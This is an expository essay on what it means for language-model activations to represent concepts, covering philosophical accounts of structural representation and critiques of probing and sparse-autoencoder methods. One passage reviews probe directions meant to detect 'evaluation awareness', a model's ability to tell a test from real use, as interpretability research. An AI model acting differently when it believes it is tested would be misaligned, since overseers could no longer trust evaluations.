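Similar items can stand for similar things without anything using the similarity. A honeybee's dance shows other bees the direction of nectar, and similar dances indicate similar directions, but a bee that follows one dance does not compare it with another. Shea calls a family of signs like this *organised*, a term from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, Shea warns against confusing organisation with structural representation, in which a relation between the vehicles itself represents a relation between the things they stand for.

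The time direction in Llama-2 might or might not represent the order of dates structurally. Giving one song's release date requires only one position on the direction. That position might represent the date because the two are correlated, but its relation to the positions of other songs would not affect the answer. The relation would matter if the model compared two songs' positions to identify the older one. Showing that the direction represents the *order* of dates structurally therefore requires a task that involves at least two dates.

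### Two questions about a language model

To apply this account to language models, Williams divides exploitation into two questions:

- *Causal sensitivity*: does later processing in the model depend on the internal relation?
- *Success relevance*: does the model's success depend on how closely that relation corresponds to this particular target?

Researchers often change an activation and see the output change. This shows that the activation affects the output, but not that the model is causally sensitive to a relation *between* activations. Williams finds some evidence of this sensitivity in an experiment where adding the same vector to the activations for different countries often moved the model's output towards their capitals, but calls for more work on the mechanism. Each relation needs its own evidence, because a model could be sensitive to the offset from one point to another without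 being sensitive to distances in general, or to whether one region of the space lies inside another.

A model could pass this test and still not represent the proposed target. Williams imagines that distances in the activation space of a frog's brain happen to match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if processing in the frog's brain depends on the activation distances, the asteroids do not help explain how the frog catches its food.

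### The world or the text

Text is a much more plausible rival target for language models than asteroids are. In a well-known thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can take the place of one of the correspondents. It can send sensible messages about coconuts without ever having come across one. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text has no access to what the text is about.

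Some philosophers have answered that a structure can mirror the world without direct contact with it. Williams thinks the problem then returns in a new form. People use words such as "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that partly reflect how similar the colours are. Suppose the model exploits a correspondence $g$ between its activations and these patterns of use, and another correspondence $k$ links the patterns to the colours. If both preserve the relevant relations, so does their combination, which takes each activation $v$ to the colour $k(g(v))$. Researchers who compare activations with colour data, as several have done, would therefore find a match even if the model exploited only the patterns of use.

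The same could be true of dates. People tend to write about songs from the same decade together, and they mention the same bands and fashions when they do. A model that captured which titles appear in similar contexts might order songs by date as a side effect. It would only need to learn some of the important statistical relations in its training data, not memorise the data.

On this view, the activations may still represent something, but only a pattern in language. One might object that the pattern exists only because people were writing about real songs and colours, so the model has indirect contact with them. Williams does not settle this, but points out that people constantly write about things that are absent, fictional or false, which weakens the link between a word and what it refers to.

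To decide between the two targets, we need cases where they differ. Williams suggests that "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with the name of its capital, Canberra, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with Abuja. A researcher could adjust a layer's geometry to fit the real capitals more closely, and separately adjust it to fit the common word pairs. If the model exploits a correspondence with the real capitals, the first change should improve its performance more than the second in at least one layer. The researcher first has to decide what counts as an improvement.

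### What counts as success

Williams gives another example of the difficulty. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, few people hear about it, and nobody retrains the model. When asked for the capital of Poland, the model still answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict the most likely next word, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

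The choice of task determines whether the model has made a mistake, and therefore which contents could explain its successes and failures. Harding lets the researcher stipulate the task. Williams prefers to look at the model's history, following Shea's account of success in animals. A frog snaps at small dark things that fly past, and frogs kept this habit because the things were usually flies. The frog therefore succeeds when it catches a fly and fails when it catches a small dark thing that is not food.

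A language model's habits come from training. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model based on how far its prediction was from the actual next token. Pretraining doesn't discourage a false continuation if it is the most likely one, so a model with no other training still succeeds when it answers "Warsaw".

Many models then go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, and may be told to prefer those that are helpful, honest and harmless. A second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward for training the model further. An answer can now count against the model because it is false. Williams therefore concludes that such a model can have the task of getting the facts right, and a model with that task fails when it answers "Warsaw".

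This conclusion seems hasty even for this example. A rater who had missed the news about Kraków would also prefer "Warsaw". Feedback rewards answers that raters *believe* are true, so it gives the model the task of tracking facts only as far as raters know or check them.

A model's task does not fully determine what the model represents. Williams points out that a model with only pretraining might still represent the real capitals as a step towards its predictions. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the correct capital and then move away from it. A model trained on feedback might still rely on patterns of words, though Williams thinks such training favours tracking the world more strongly than pretraining does. The task does determine whether to score the experiment by the probability of the text, as for the pretrained model, or by the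 truth of the answers, as for the model trained on feedback.

This affects the claim about the time direction. The proposed task was to state when a work came out, scored by the error in years. That score suits a version of Llama-2 trained to give true answers. For a version with only pretraining, Williams would score how probable the answer is as a continuation of the text. If most writers date a 1969 song to 1970, the answer "1970" is a mistake under the first score and a success under the second.

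Rupert (2021) disputes the central role of success. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, another contribution to the discussion of Shea's book, he argues that cognitive scientists try to explain patterns of behaviour whether or not they are successes. For example, people who see the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to list furniture, which is neither a success nor a failure. Shea replies that properties of the vehicles explain such cases, while success and failure help us to work out what representations are and what fixes their content. For language models, this suggests establishing what a feature represents on tasks with a clear standard of success, and only then using it to explain stranger outputs. But this approach gives little guidance for tasks without such a standard, such as writing a poem.

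### Detectors and structural representations

A *detector*, or indicator, is an internal state that responds to the presence of one kind of thing. A latent that is active only on songs from the 1970s would be a detector. Defenders of structural representation usually regard detectors as less interesting than structural representations and different in kind, but some philosophers doubt that the two differ in kind.

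In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga explains the doubt using crickets, which have evolved to hear the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose that a cell in a cricket's ear fires 50 times as fast when there is ultrasound as when there is not. The relation between its two firing rates then corresponds to a relation between ultrasound and ordinary noise. The cricket also escapes because each firing rate occurs with the right sound. If this is enough for exploiting a structure, then detectors are structural representations too. Artiga reports that Morgan, Nirshberg and Shapiro, among others, have argued for this conclusion.

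On this view, structural representations and detectors differ only in degree. A direction might distinguish single years, or only decades, or only works from before and after 1985. In the last case it is effectively a detector, but it is hard to say how coarse its distinctions can get before it stops being a structural representation.

Artiga points out that a stricter definition excludes the cricket's cell. Someone who uses a map to travel from Paris to Berlin relies on the distances between the dots as well as on which dot stands for which city. The cricket reacts to its cell's current state and never uses the relation between the two states. Shea says the same of vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. These predators can be ranked by how high off the ground they usually are, and some relation among the calls mirrors that ranking, but the monkeys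 respond to each call separately.

Artiga is not fully satisfied with the stricter definition either. If we need further conditions to exclude detectors, those conditions, rather than structure, may explain representation, and the things that meet them may not form a single scientific kind. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes structure will explain what representation is in general. It matters less for testing a feature, because claims about detection and claims about structural representation still need different evidence. A latent could detect songs from the 1970s perfectly even if the model had no relation that puts the 1970s between the 1960s and the 1980s.

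In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin thinks that philosophers use "structural representation" for at least four different things. One is a *map*, a single vehicle whose parts mirror the parts of its target. Another is a *simulation*, in which changes inside the system mirror changes in the target, as when a shop's computer subtracts each sale from its record of the stock. A third is a *space* of separate vehicles, such as the points in a network's activation space, and the fourth concerns a system's dynamics. Claims about directions in activation space mostly belong with the third, so even firm evidence that rats have maps would not show that language models have them.

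Facchin also separates the question of why something is a representation from the question of why it represents one thing rather than another. The rival explanation based on text statistics mainly concerns the second question. A critic could accept that Llama-2's time direction represents something but deny that it represents dates.

### What people can infer from a network's structure

Other sceptics doubt that scientists can learn about the world from a network's internal structure. According to Kieval's *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Florian Boge argued in 2022 that this structure is not conceptually rich enough to support inferences from parts of the network to aspects of the target. Many artificial neurons respond to confusing mixtures of properties, and some of the weights between neurons may have no meaning.

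Emily Sullivan replied in 2023 that this asks for too much similarity. Scientists learn from toy models that barely resemble their targets because they know how to interpret the models, and Sullivan thinks deep networks represent in much the same way. Kieval is not convinced, because people who use a toy model divide it into parts and say what each part stands for, whereas people who apply a general-purpose network to a scientific problem usually just read off its predictions.

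Interpretability researchers do try to say what the parts stand for, but Kieval thinks this answers a different question. Probes and interventions may show that a network uses certain information, which helps explain the network, but they do not automatically give people good grounds for conclusions about the target. This is compatible with Shea's account, which requires the system itself to use the correspondence. For example, Llama-2 might rely on its time direction to date songs even if a historian had no good reason to trust an undated song's position along that direction.

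Kieval thinks scientists can get such a reason by building background knowledge of the target into a network's architecture. Llama-2 is a general-purpose language model with no theory of history built into it, so the historian would first have to check the direction against songs whose dates are certain.

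## Testing with probes whether the concept can be read out

The usual first test of a feature is to check its direction against cases with known answers. This addresses Harding's Information criterion, which requires that the activations bear information about the property.

### Training a probe

A probe needs texts labeled by whether the concept is present. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) took sentences from a free online library and had GPT-4o use each as a template for two new texts, one that shows ambition and one that doesn't. In one pair, Jake aims "to reach a million followers this year", while Sarah only needs the followers to see something. Matching the texts this way makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting differences in sentence structure.

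They ran all 11,854 texts through Llama-3-8B and, at each layer, recorded either the last token's activation or the average activation over all tokens. They trained probes on 70% of the examples, used 10% for validation and kept 20% for the final test.

Their probe is a linear classifier, which turns a weighted sum of the activation's 4,096 numbers into a probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts the weights to lower the *cross-entropy loss*, the average of $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. The loss on an example is zero if $q$ is 1 and one bit if $q$ is 1/2. On the test set, the ambition probe at layer 15 was right 91% of the time.

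One simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that this direction separates the two classes badly if activations within each class also vary a lot along it. A *discriminant* direction corrects for that variation. The same labelled data can therefore yield several directions for one concept.

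### From the loss to information

Let $Z$ be the label and $h$ the activation. The entropy $H(Z)$ measures our uncertainty about the label before we see the activation, and $H(Z\mid h)$ measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference:

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h).$$

We can't calculate $H(Z\mid h)$ directly, because it depends on the true probability $p$ of each label given each activation. But a probe's expected loss $L$ can never be lower than $H(Z\mid h)$. If $g$ is the probability that the probe assigns,

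$$L=\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 g(Z\mid h)]=H(Z\mid h)+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,g(\cdot\mid h))\big].$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so $L\geq H(Z\mid h)$ and therefore

$$I(Z;h)\geq H(Z)-L.$$

Harding takes this bound from Pimentel and colleagues' *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). Harding counts activations as carrying information about a property if someone can find a probe for that property whose loss is below some threshold.

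Suppose half of the texts show ambition, so $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. A loss of 0.25 bits then guarantees at least 0.75 bits of information. If only 5% of the texts show ambition, $H(Z)$ is about 0.29 bits, and the same loss guarantees less than 0.04 bits. We therefore need to know how common each label is to interpret a loss.

The bound applies to the expected loss, which a test set can only estimate. It is also one-sided. A high loss is weak evidence that the information is missing, because a better probe might have found it.

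A more basic problem is that mutual information ignores how hard information is to extract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the example of an encrypted document, which carries the same information about its topic as the original. By this measure, a network can't add information about a text's properties, because it computes its activations from the text. They prefer to measure *usable information*, which counts only what a chosen family of probes can extract. A network can add usable information about a property by making it easier to read, for instance by representing it along a direction in activation space.

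### How much of the work the probe does

A flexible probe may succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains it for a probe that predicts parts of speech. Such a probe could memorise that "walk" is a verb, without using anything the network computed about the sentence. To build a *control task*, researchers assign a random part of speech to each word in the vocabulary and relabel the corpus to match. They then train a second probe on these labels. The first probe's accuracy minus the second's is the *selectivity*, which is low if the second probe, which can only memorise the assigned labels, is almost as accurate as the first.

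Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. But selectivity can mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe got 74.48% of the random labels right, only 19.80 percentage points below its accuracy on the real ones. That made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested otherwise. An activation that identifies the word helps a probe predict its random label, since each word always has the same one, but the control assumes that activations can't help. Pimentel and colleagues object that giving each word a fixed label also makes the control unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb.

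Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. This seems too strong, because a probe that reads a nuisance attribute can also be highly selective.

A good control preserves the most likely shortcut in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a state from a model's chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading only the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. On average, the real probes' *AUROC* is higher than this control's by 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 as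 chance.

As a different check, Abdelwahab and colleagues shuffled the training labels and tested the resulting probes on the true labels. Accuracy fell to about 50%. This result reveals little about how much the probes can memorise, because a probe trained on labels unrelated to the texts should score about 50% on the true labels regardless. In Hewitt and Liang's control, by contrast, memorising raises test accuracy because the test labels follow the same random rule as the training labels.

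As their other check, they limited the probe's capacity by compressing the activations before training it. At layer 15, the probe still got 78% right with 40 numbers and 80% with 80, compared with 91% with all 4,096. Smaller probes also need less training data, according to *On the data requirements of probing* (2022).

Researchers disagree about how simple a probe should be. A larger family of probes can give a tighter bound on mutual information, but a smaller one better measures how accessible the information is. Harding argues that a probe should be a plausible stand-in for the rest of the network. If later layers could only read the activation linearly, a nonlinear probe would be the wrong test. Real language models are not linear, so this criterion doesn't determine which probe to use, but it gives a basis for choosing.

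### How much the words alone would give

A language model looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token before its first layer. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged these lists over each text, and a probe on the average was already 87% accurate for ambition, so much of the probe's success on short texts may come from vocabulary. In 32-sentence stories, the scores from a probe on running averages stopped tracking where ambition appeared, but the scores from a probe on the latest token's activation still rose and fell with it. The network's processing clearly matters more in these longer stories.

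Researchers can run a similar baseline without a network. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes that detect unsafe prompts with classifiers that see only word counts, pairs of adjacent words, short character sequences or prompt length. The classifiers use the same data split as the probes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tests whether probes can predict tokens that a model has not yet written. For ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline that used only how common each token was.

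A randomly initialised network is another useful baseline. It has the same architecture but has learned nothing, so if a probe works as well on it as on the trained network, the probe gives no evidence of a learned representation. A similar comparison is possible when developers save copies of a model during training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured selectivity for 12 properties of text in Pythia models from training step 1 to step 143,000 to see when each property became easier to read.

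Subtracting a baseline can hide something, though. Imagine activations that encode a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it open. A probe on these activations would do worse than one that sees only the word, because most words are unambiguous. Yet the activations contain exactly what the word leaves out. Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the baseline $B$ to both probes, a method they call *conditional probing*, and calculate

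$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;h])-\mathrm{Perf}([B;0]),$$

where Perf is the probe's performance and the zeros fill the place of the missing activation. They tried this on ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word embeddings. With ordinary subtraction, usable information about parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second. With conditional probing it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. About half of what the second layer had lost was therefore information that the word embeddings already contained.

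### Accurate probes that respond to a nuisance

A probe can pass all of these checks and still respond to something other than its target. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows why accuracy can't reveal this. Let $T$ be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let $N$ be the same for the food. Now compare the scores $T$ and $T+\alpha N$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Here $\alpha$ is 0.5:

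| Service | Food | $T$ | $T+0.5N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |

Both scores put every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. But if somebody rewrites only the sentence about the food, only the second score changes.

Klein tested how much this matters in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with four pairs of target and nuisance. Each pair and model had 70 standard probes, which differed in layer, training method and settings. In the main condition, the nuisance agreed with the target in 90% of the training examples. This is close to the rates in the biographies Klein used, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

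Klein measured sensitivity to the nuisance using edits meant to change only the nuisance. People had written the edits to the restaurant reviews, and a language model made the others, for instance by swapping the pronouns and first name in a biography or by replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". Klein kept only the edits that two language models both accepted. The measure, $\mathrm{CF}_N$, is the average change in the probe's score divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. A value of 0 means the edits cause no net shift, and a value of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would.

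The table gives the range of $\mathrm{CF}_N$ among probes that were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, within a margin of 0.01 AUROC.

| Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment about service | Sentiment about food | .54–.83 | .25–.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | .09–.42 | .11–.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation words | .03–.12 | .02–.11 |
| Negative product review | First person | .11–.22 | .06–.25 |

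For some of the "service" probes, changing the food sentence moved the score most of the way to the opposite verdict on the service. Choosing the most accurate probe doesn't reliably help, because the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −.61 to +.38 across the settings.

In ordinary product reviews, negation is much more common when the review is negative, but the first person is about equally common in negative and positive reviews. In the two product-review settings, Klein tied each of them to sentiment equally strongly in the training data, and the probes came to depend on the first person at least as much as on negation. This suggests that the problem comes from the correlation in the probe's own training data, whether or not it exists elsewhere.

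Training on data in which target and nuisance were uncorrelated removed most of the effect. The average shift fell to within .08 of zero in every setting except the restaurant reviews, where the best Qwen probes still showed shifts of .02 to .28. Part of the reason seems to be that the directions for service and food sentiment are similar in activation space, with cosines of .65 to .83, perhaps because both involve praise.

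Researchers often can't balance their data, so Klein also looked for a better way to choose among finished probes. The most useful rule was to pick the probe that best ranks the examples in which target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews with good service and bad food. This requires labels for the nuisance but no edits. For Qwen, it lowered $\mathrm{CF}_N$ from .69 to .54 on the restaurant reviews and from .22 to .13 on the biographies, while AUROC fell by at most .012 on average. When Klein added probes trained after removing the nuisance direction from the activations, the same rule brought $\mathrm{CF}_N$ down to .34 and .03. The rule is still only a way to choose among probes, because a score that tracked only the absence of the nuisance would also rank those examples perfectly.

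The edits are not perfect either. Two other language models flagged between 12% and 22% of the accepted negation edits as having changed the opinion or a fact, or as having broken the text. Each test also covers only a nuisance variable that someone has already identified.

### Whether the concept has one location

Equally accurate probes can also read different parts of the activation space. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, study *subspaces*, each of which contains all the points one can reach by combining a few directions. They train new linear probes on the part of each activation inside the subspace and on the part outside it, which gives four measures:

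- *Retention* is the accuracy for the concept inside the subspace.
- *Leakage* is the accuracy for the concept outside it.
- *Purity* is the error rate for a different concept inside it.
- *Interference* is the error rate for the different concept outside it.

A subspace *contains* a concept if retention is high and leakage is low. It is *disentangled* from the other concept if purity is high and interference is low.

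They used short biographies to look for gender in BERT, an earlier language model. They took one subspace from the weights of an ordinary linear probe and another from LEACE, a method for erasing concepts. Retention was 99.3% for both. But a new probe could still identify gender 98.7% of the time after they removed the linear probe's subspace, compared with 58.6% after they removed the LEACE subspace. Always guessing the more common gender would give 53.5%.

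BERT's activations therefore contain redundant information about gender, and an accurate probe finds only one way of reading it. This is a serious problem for claims about structure, because different representations of a concept may be structured differently. A neuron, a straight direction and a curve were all candidates for how Llama-2 represents dates, and the order or spacing of dates in one may not hold in another. Naowarat and colleagues argue that researchers should draw conclusions about a concept's structure from a subspace only after showing that the subspace contains the concept.

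Disentanglement can also hold in only one direction. The gender subspaces did not help predict which of 28 professions a person had. But a probe on LEACE's profession subspace predicted gender with an error rate of 26.6%, compared with 46.5% for guessing, and removing that subspace raised the gender error from 0.9% to 15.1%.

These figures use separate data for finding the subspace, training the new probes and testing them. The separation matters because LEACE guarantees zero leakage only on the data used to find the subspace. In the speech model HuBERT, LEACE's subspace for speakers gave only 48.9% accuracy on speakers absent from the data used to find it, compared with 79.9% for the full activations.

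### Testing several concepts together

Ordinary text makes it hard to tell whether two concepts are entangled in the network or just correlated in the data. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, avoided this problem by generating 382,459 training sentences from a grammar. Each sentence has a label for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science), and the researchers could set how often, say, positive sentiment occurred with science.

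They first checked that each probe did well on its own concept and no better than chance on the others. Testing one concept at a time leaves out the check on other concepts. They then increased the correlation between two concepts in the training data. The probes' scores matched the correct labels equally well until the correlation reached 0.5, and got worse after that.

Treating a correlation of 0.5 as a safe limit would be risky. When Klein's target and nuisance agreed in 70% of the training examples (a correlation of 0.4), the most accurate Qwen probes for service still had a $\mathrm{CF}_N$ between .15 and .54. Food and service sentiment are probably much harder to separate than sentiment and scientific subject matter.

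Mueller and colleagues also compared probes with other *featurizers*, methods that turn activations into more interpretable features. They measured whether each feature predicts only one concept, and whether each concept depends on only one feature. Sparse autoencoder latents did well on the first measure but poorly on the second. Even good scores did not guarantee that changing a latent would change only one concept.

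### How a direction depends on its prompts

Some concepts have no natural collection of labelled texts, so researchers write prompts to evoke them. To look for *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, they take the average activation on prompts that announce a test and subtract the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. They then score how well the resulting direction separates other prompts of the two kinds. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, all containing the same tasks, and combined them into 36 pairs.

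Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks were almost identical, with an average cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls as models get larger. Noël could get either result from the same four Qwen2.5 models by changing only the "ordinary use" prompt in the pair. Three versions of the pair gave correlations between score and size of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82.

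Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slopes were similar on separate halves of the test items, so the result is not just noise. Adding more test items would hardly improve comparisons between models. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison needs about nine pairs of wordings, whereas current practice is to use one, and even nine are enough only if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

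The "test" items were mostly multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests, so a classifier given only word counts separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also built directions with no content by randomly switching which prompt in each pair counted as the test. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores they were meant to match, partly because the usual method reports the best layer and ignores the direction's sign, which raises the score expected by chance.

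*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses random directions as a similar baseline. Beating such a baseline is evidence that a direction carries information about the concept, but not that the model uses that information. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), one direction clearly beat such a baseline, but removing that direction did not change the model's behaviour. Noël's results show only that a score from one pair of prompts is poor evidence for or against a model representing that it is being tested.

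### What a probing report should contain

For the time direction in Llama-2, a report that dealt with these problems would include the following.

- *The data and the split.* An artist's songs usually fall within a few years of one another, and the inputs include the artist's name. All the works of one artist should therefore be on the same side of the split, or the probe could succeed by recognising names.
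- *The score and every choice behind it.* These choices include the layer, the token, the type of probe and how the researcher selected them. In Noël's study, details that published descriptions left out, such as which tokens to drop before averaging, accounted for 27.5% of the variation in scores.
- *The baselines.* The most useful one here is probably conditional probing with the words of the title and the artist's name as the baseline, since it would show what the activation adds to them.
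- *The nuisances, by name.* Nobody can turn a song into a book without changing the work, so Klein's edits are not available for that nuisance. But a researcher can check whether the score separates songs from books that came out in the same year.
- *Leakage.* If a new probe can still predict dates after the researcher removes the direction, the report should call it *a* direction for dates, not *the* direction.
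- *The result for every prompt.* An average would hide a direction that orders songs correctly after one wording and badly after another.

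## Testing whether one neuron or learned feature tracks the concept

Unlike a probe, a neuron or sparse autoencoder latent has no concept assigned to it in advance, so a researcher has to look for one that fits.

David Bau and colleagues introduced an early version of this search, *network dissection*, in 2017 for networks that process images. They marked the regions of each picture where a unit was most active and compared them with regions that people had labelled with concepts. Some units were active on wheels, for example, and others on grass. Freiesleben reviews this kind of evidence and finds it weak, because the activity of a single unit is often only loosely associated with the concept it supposedly represents. Network dissection also needed a list of concepts in advance. For latents, researchers now usually have a language model propose the concept.

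### How a latent gets its label

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for labelling latents. A latent *fires* on a passage when its strength there is above zero. One language model reads passages on which the latent fires, usually those where it is strongest, and writes a short description. If these passages contain "freind", "adress" and "recieve", the description might be "typos". A second model then uses the description to predict which new passages the latent fires on. A dictionary typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 latents, so people check only a small sample, often about a hundred. *DECODE* warns that errors may go unnoticed because language models both write and grade the descriptions.

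A latent's strongest examples can mislead because it may fire weakly on quite different text. A latent might fire most strongly on court judgments but weakly on any formal prose, so "court judgments" would be the wrong label for most of its firings. Some researchers therefore sample the whole range of strengths. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes giving the labelling model up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quartile of the latent's nonzero strengths. The method in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also includes documents on which the latent does not fire. A model checks a description by using it to predict roughly how strongly the latent responds to each new document.

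Even a sample from the whole range contains only firings unless researchers add other passages, and firings cannot reveal what the latent misses.

### Counting misses and false firings

Suppose we have 10,000 passages, of which 200 are legal text. A latent labeled "legal text" fires on 90 passages, 81 of which are legal.

| | Latent fires | Latent does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 81 | 119 | 200 |
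| Not legal | 9 | 9,791 | 9,800 |
| Total | 90 | 9,910 | 10,000 |

*Precision* is the share of firings that are correct, 81/90 = 0.90. *Recall* is the share of legal passages on which the latent fires, 81/200 ≈ 0.41. The *overlap*, or intersection over union, divides the correct firings by all passages that are legal, make the latent fire, or both:

$$\frac{81}{81+9+119}=\frac{81}{209}\approx 0.39.$$

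Network dissection used this measure to compare image regions. Many papers on latents instead report *F1*, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is about 0.56 here.

Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because the latent matches the labels on 98.7% of the passages, but a latent that never fired would match them on 98%. Precision depends on how common the concept is. If only 20 of the 10,000 passages were legal and the latent fired at the same rates on legal and non-legal passages, we would expect about eight correct firings and nine false ones, so precision would fall to about 0.47.

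The usual scores for automatic labels barely drop when a latent has low recall. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical version in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They gave a language model the description of a latent, 50 passages on which it fired and 50 random passages on which it did not, and measured how often the model could tell the two groups apart. With the label "legal text", a perfect judge of legal text would get about 45 of the 50 firing passages right. The judge would also get about 49 of the 50 non-firing passages right, because only 1.2% of the passages on which the latent doesn't fire are legal. The label would score 94%, although the latent misses more than half of all legal text.

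Pero and Suárez's terms for inaccurate scientific models can be extended to these errors, although they do not make this comparison. The 119 misses resemble abstraction, because the passages are legal but the latent does not mark them as legal. The nine false firings resemble pretence, because the latent marks legal content that isn't there. The comparison is less secure for the misses, because when the latent does not fire, the network may represent the passage as not legal, or it may encode the information elsewhere.

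### Concepts divided among several latents

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied misses on a task with a clear right answer, identifying the first letter of a token. They mainly used Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained on it. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with few active latents per token, and the reverse in dictionaries with many.

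One reason for low recall is *splitting*, where different latents cover different parts of a concept. In one dictionary, one latent fired on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Because each part is recognisable, splitting does little harm once we know about it.

To detect a split, Chanin and colleagues used a *k-sparse probe*, a linear probe that can use only $k$ latents. They started with the best single latent and added others one at a time. If another latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. In clear cases, such as the two latents for L, the rise was between 0.05 and 0.1. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same threshold and counts a latent as representing a first letter only if its F1 is above 0.4, a standard the legal latent would meet.

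*Absorption* is harder to notice. In another dictionary, a latent identifies tokens that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". A more specific latent, for variants of "short", fires instead. The specific latent's direction has only about a fifth of the main latent's cosine with a probe for S, but it is about five times as strong on this word, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. When Chanin and colleagues set this latent to zero, the model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they removed any other latent. When they first removed the S direction from the latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

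This happens because a standard sparse autoencoder is trained with a penalty on the strengths of its latents. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1. With a separate latent for each, the word "short" needs two latents of strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours a general latent that doesn't fire when the specific one does. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial data. Their autoencoder recovered four features perfectly when these occurred independently, but when the second feature occurred only together with the first, the first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present.

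To measure absorption in a real model, they looked for tokens that a probe classified correctly but every latent in the split missed. They counted one of these tokens as absorbed if removing one latent had a much larger effect than removing any other, and that latent pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The *absorption rate* is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe correctly identified. It was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, and some absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure leaves out cases where several latents absorb a concept together.

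So the main latent misses the concept on the word "short", even though the network still represents it. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) likewise caution against treating an inactive latent as evidence that information is absent. When a group of latents or a probe's direction covers the concept much better than any single latent, it is also a better candidate for the vehicle.

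Some divisions make no sense to people. Kim and colleagues describe *incoherent splitting*, in which two latents might, for example, fire on different arbitrary sets of mathematical terms. Each latent looks fine on its own, so the problem is visible only by comparing similar latents in pairs.

### Labels that fit too much

A latent can also have mixed meanings. If it fires on both legal text and recipes, a label that mentions only one will miss many of its firings. Kim and colleagues use a separate category, *noisy activation*, for latents whose examples have no coherent pattern.

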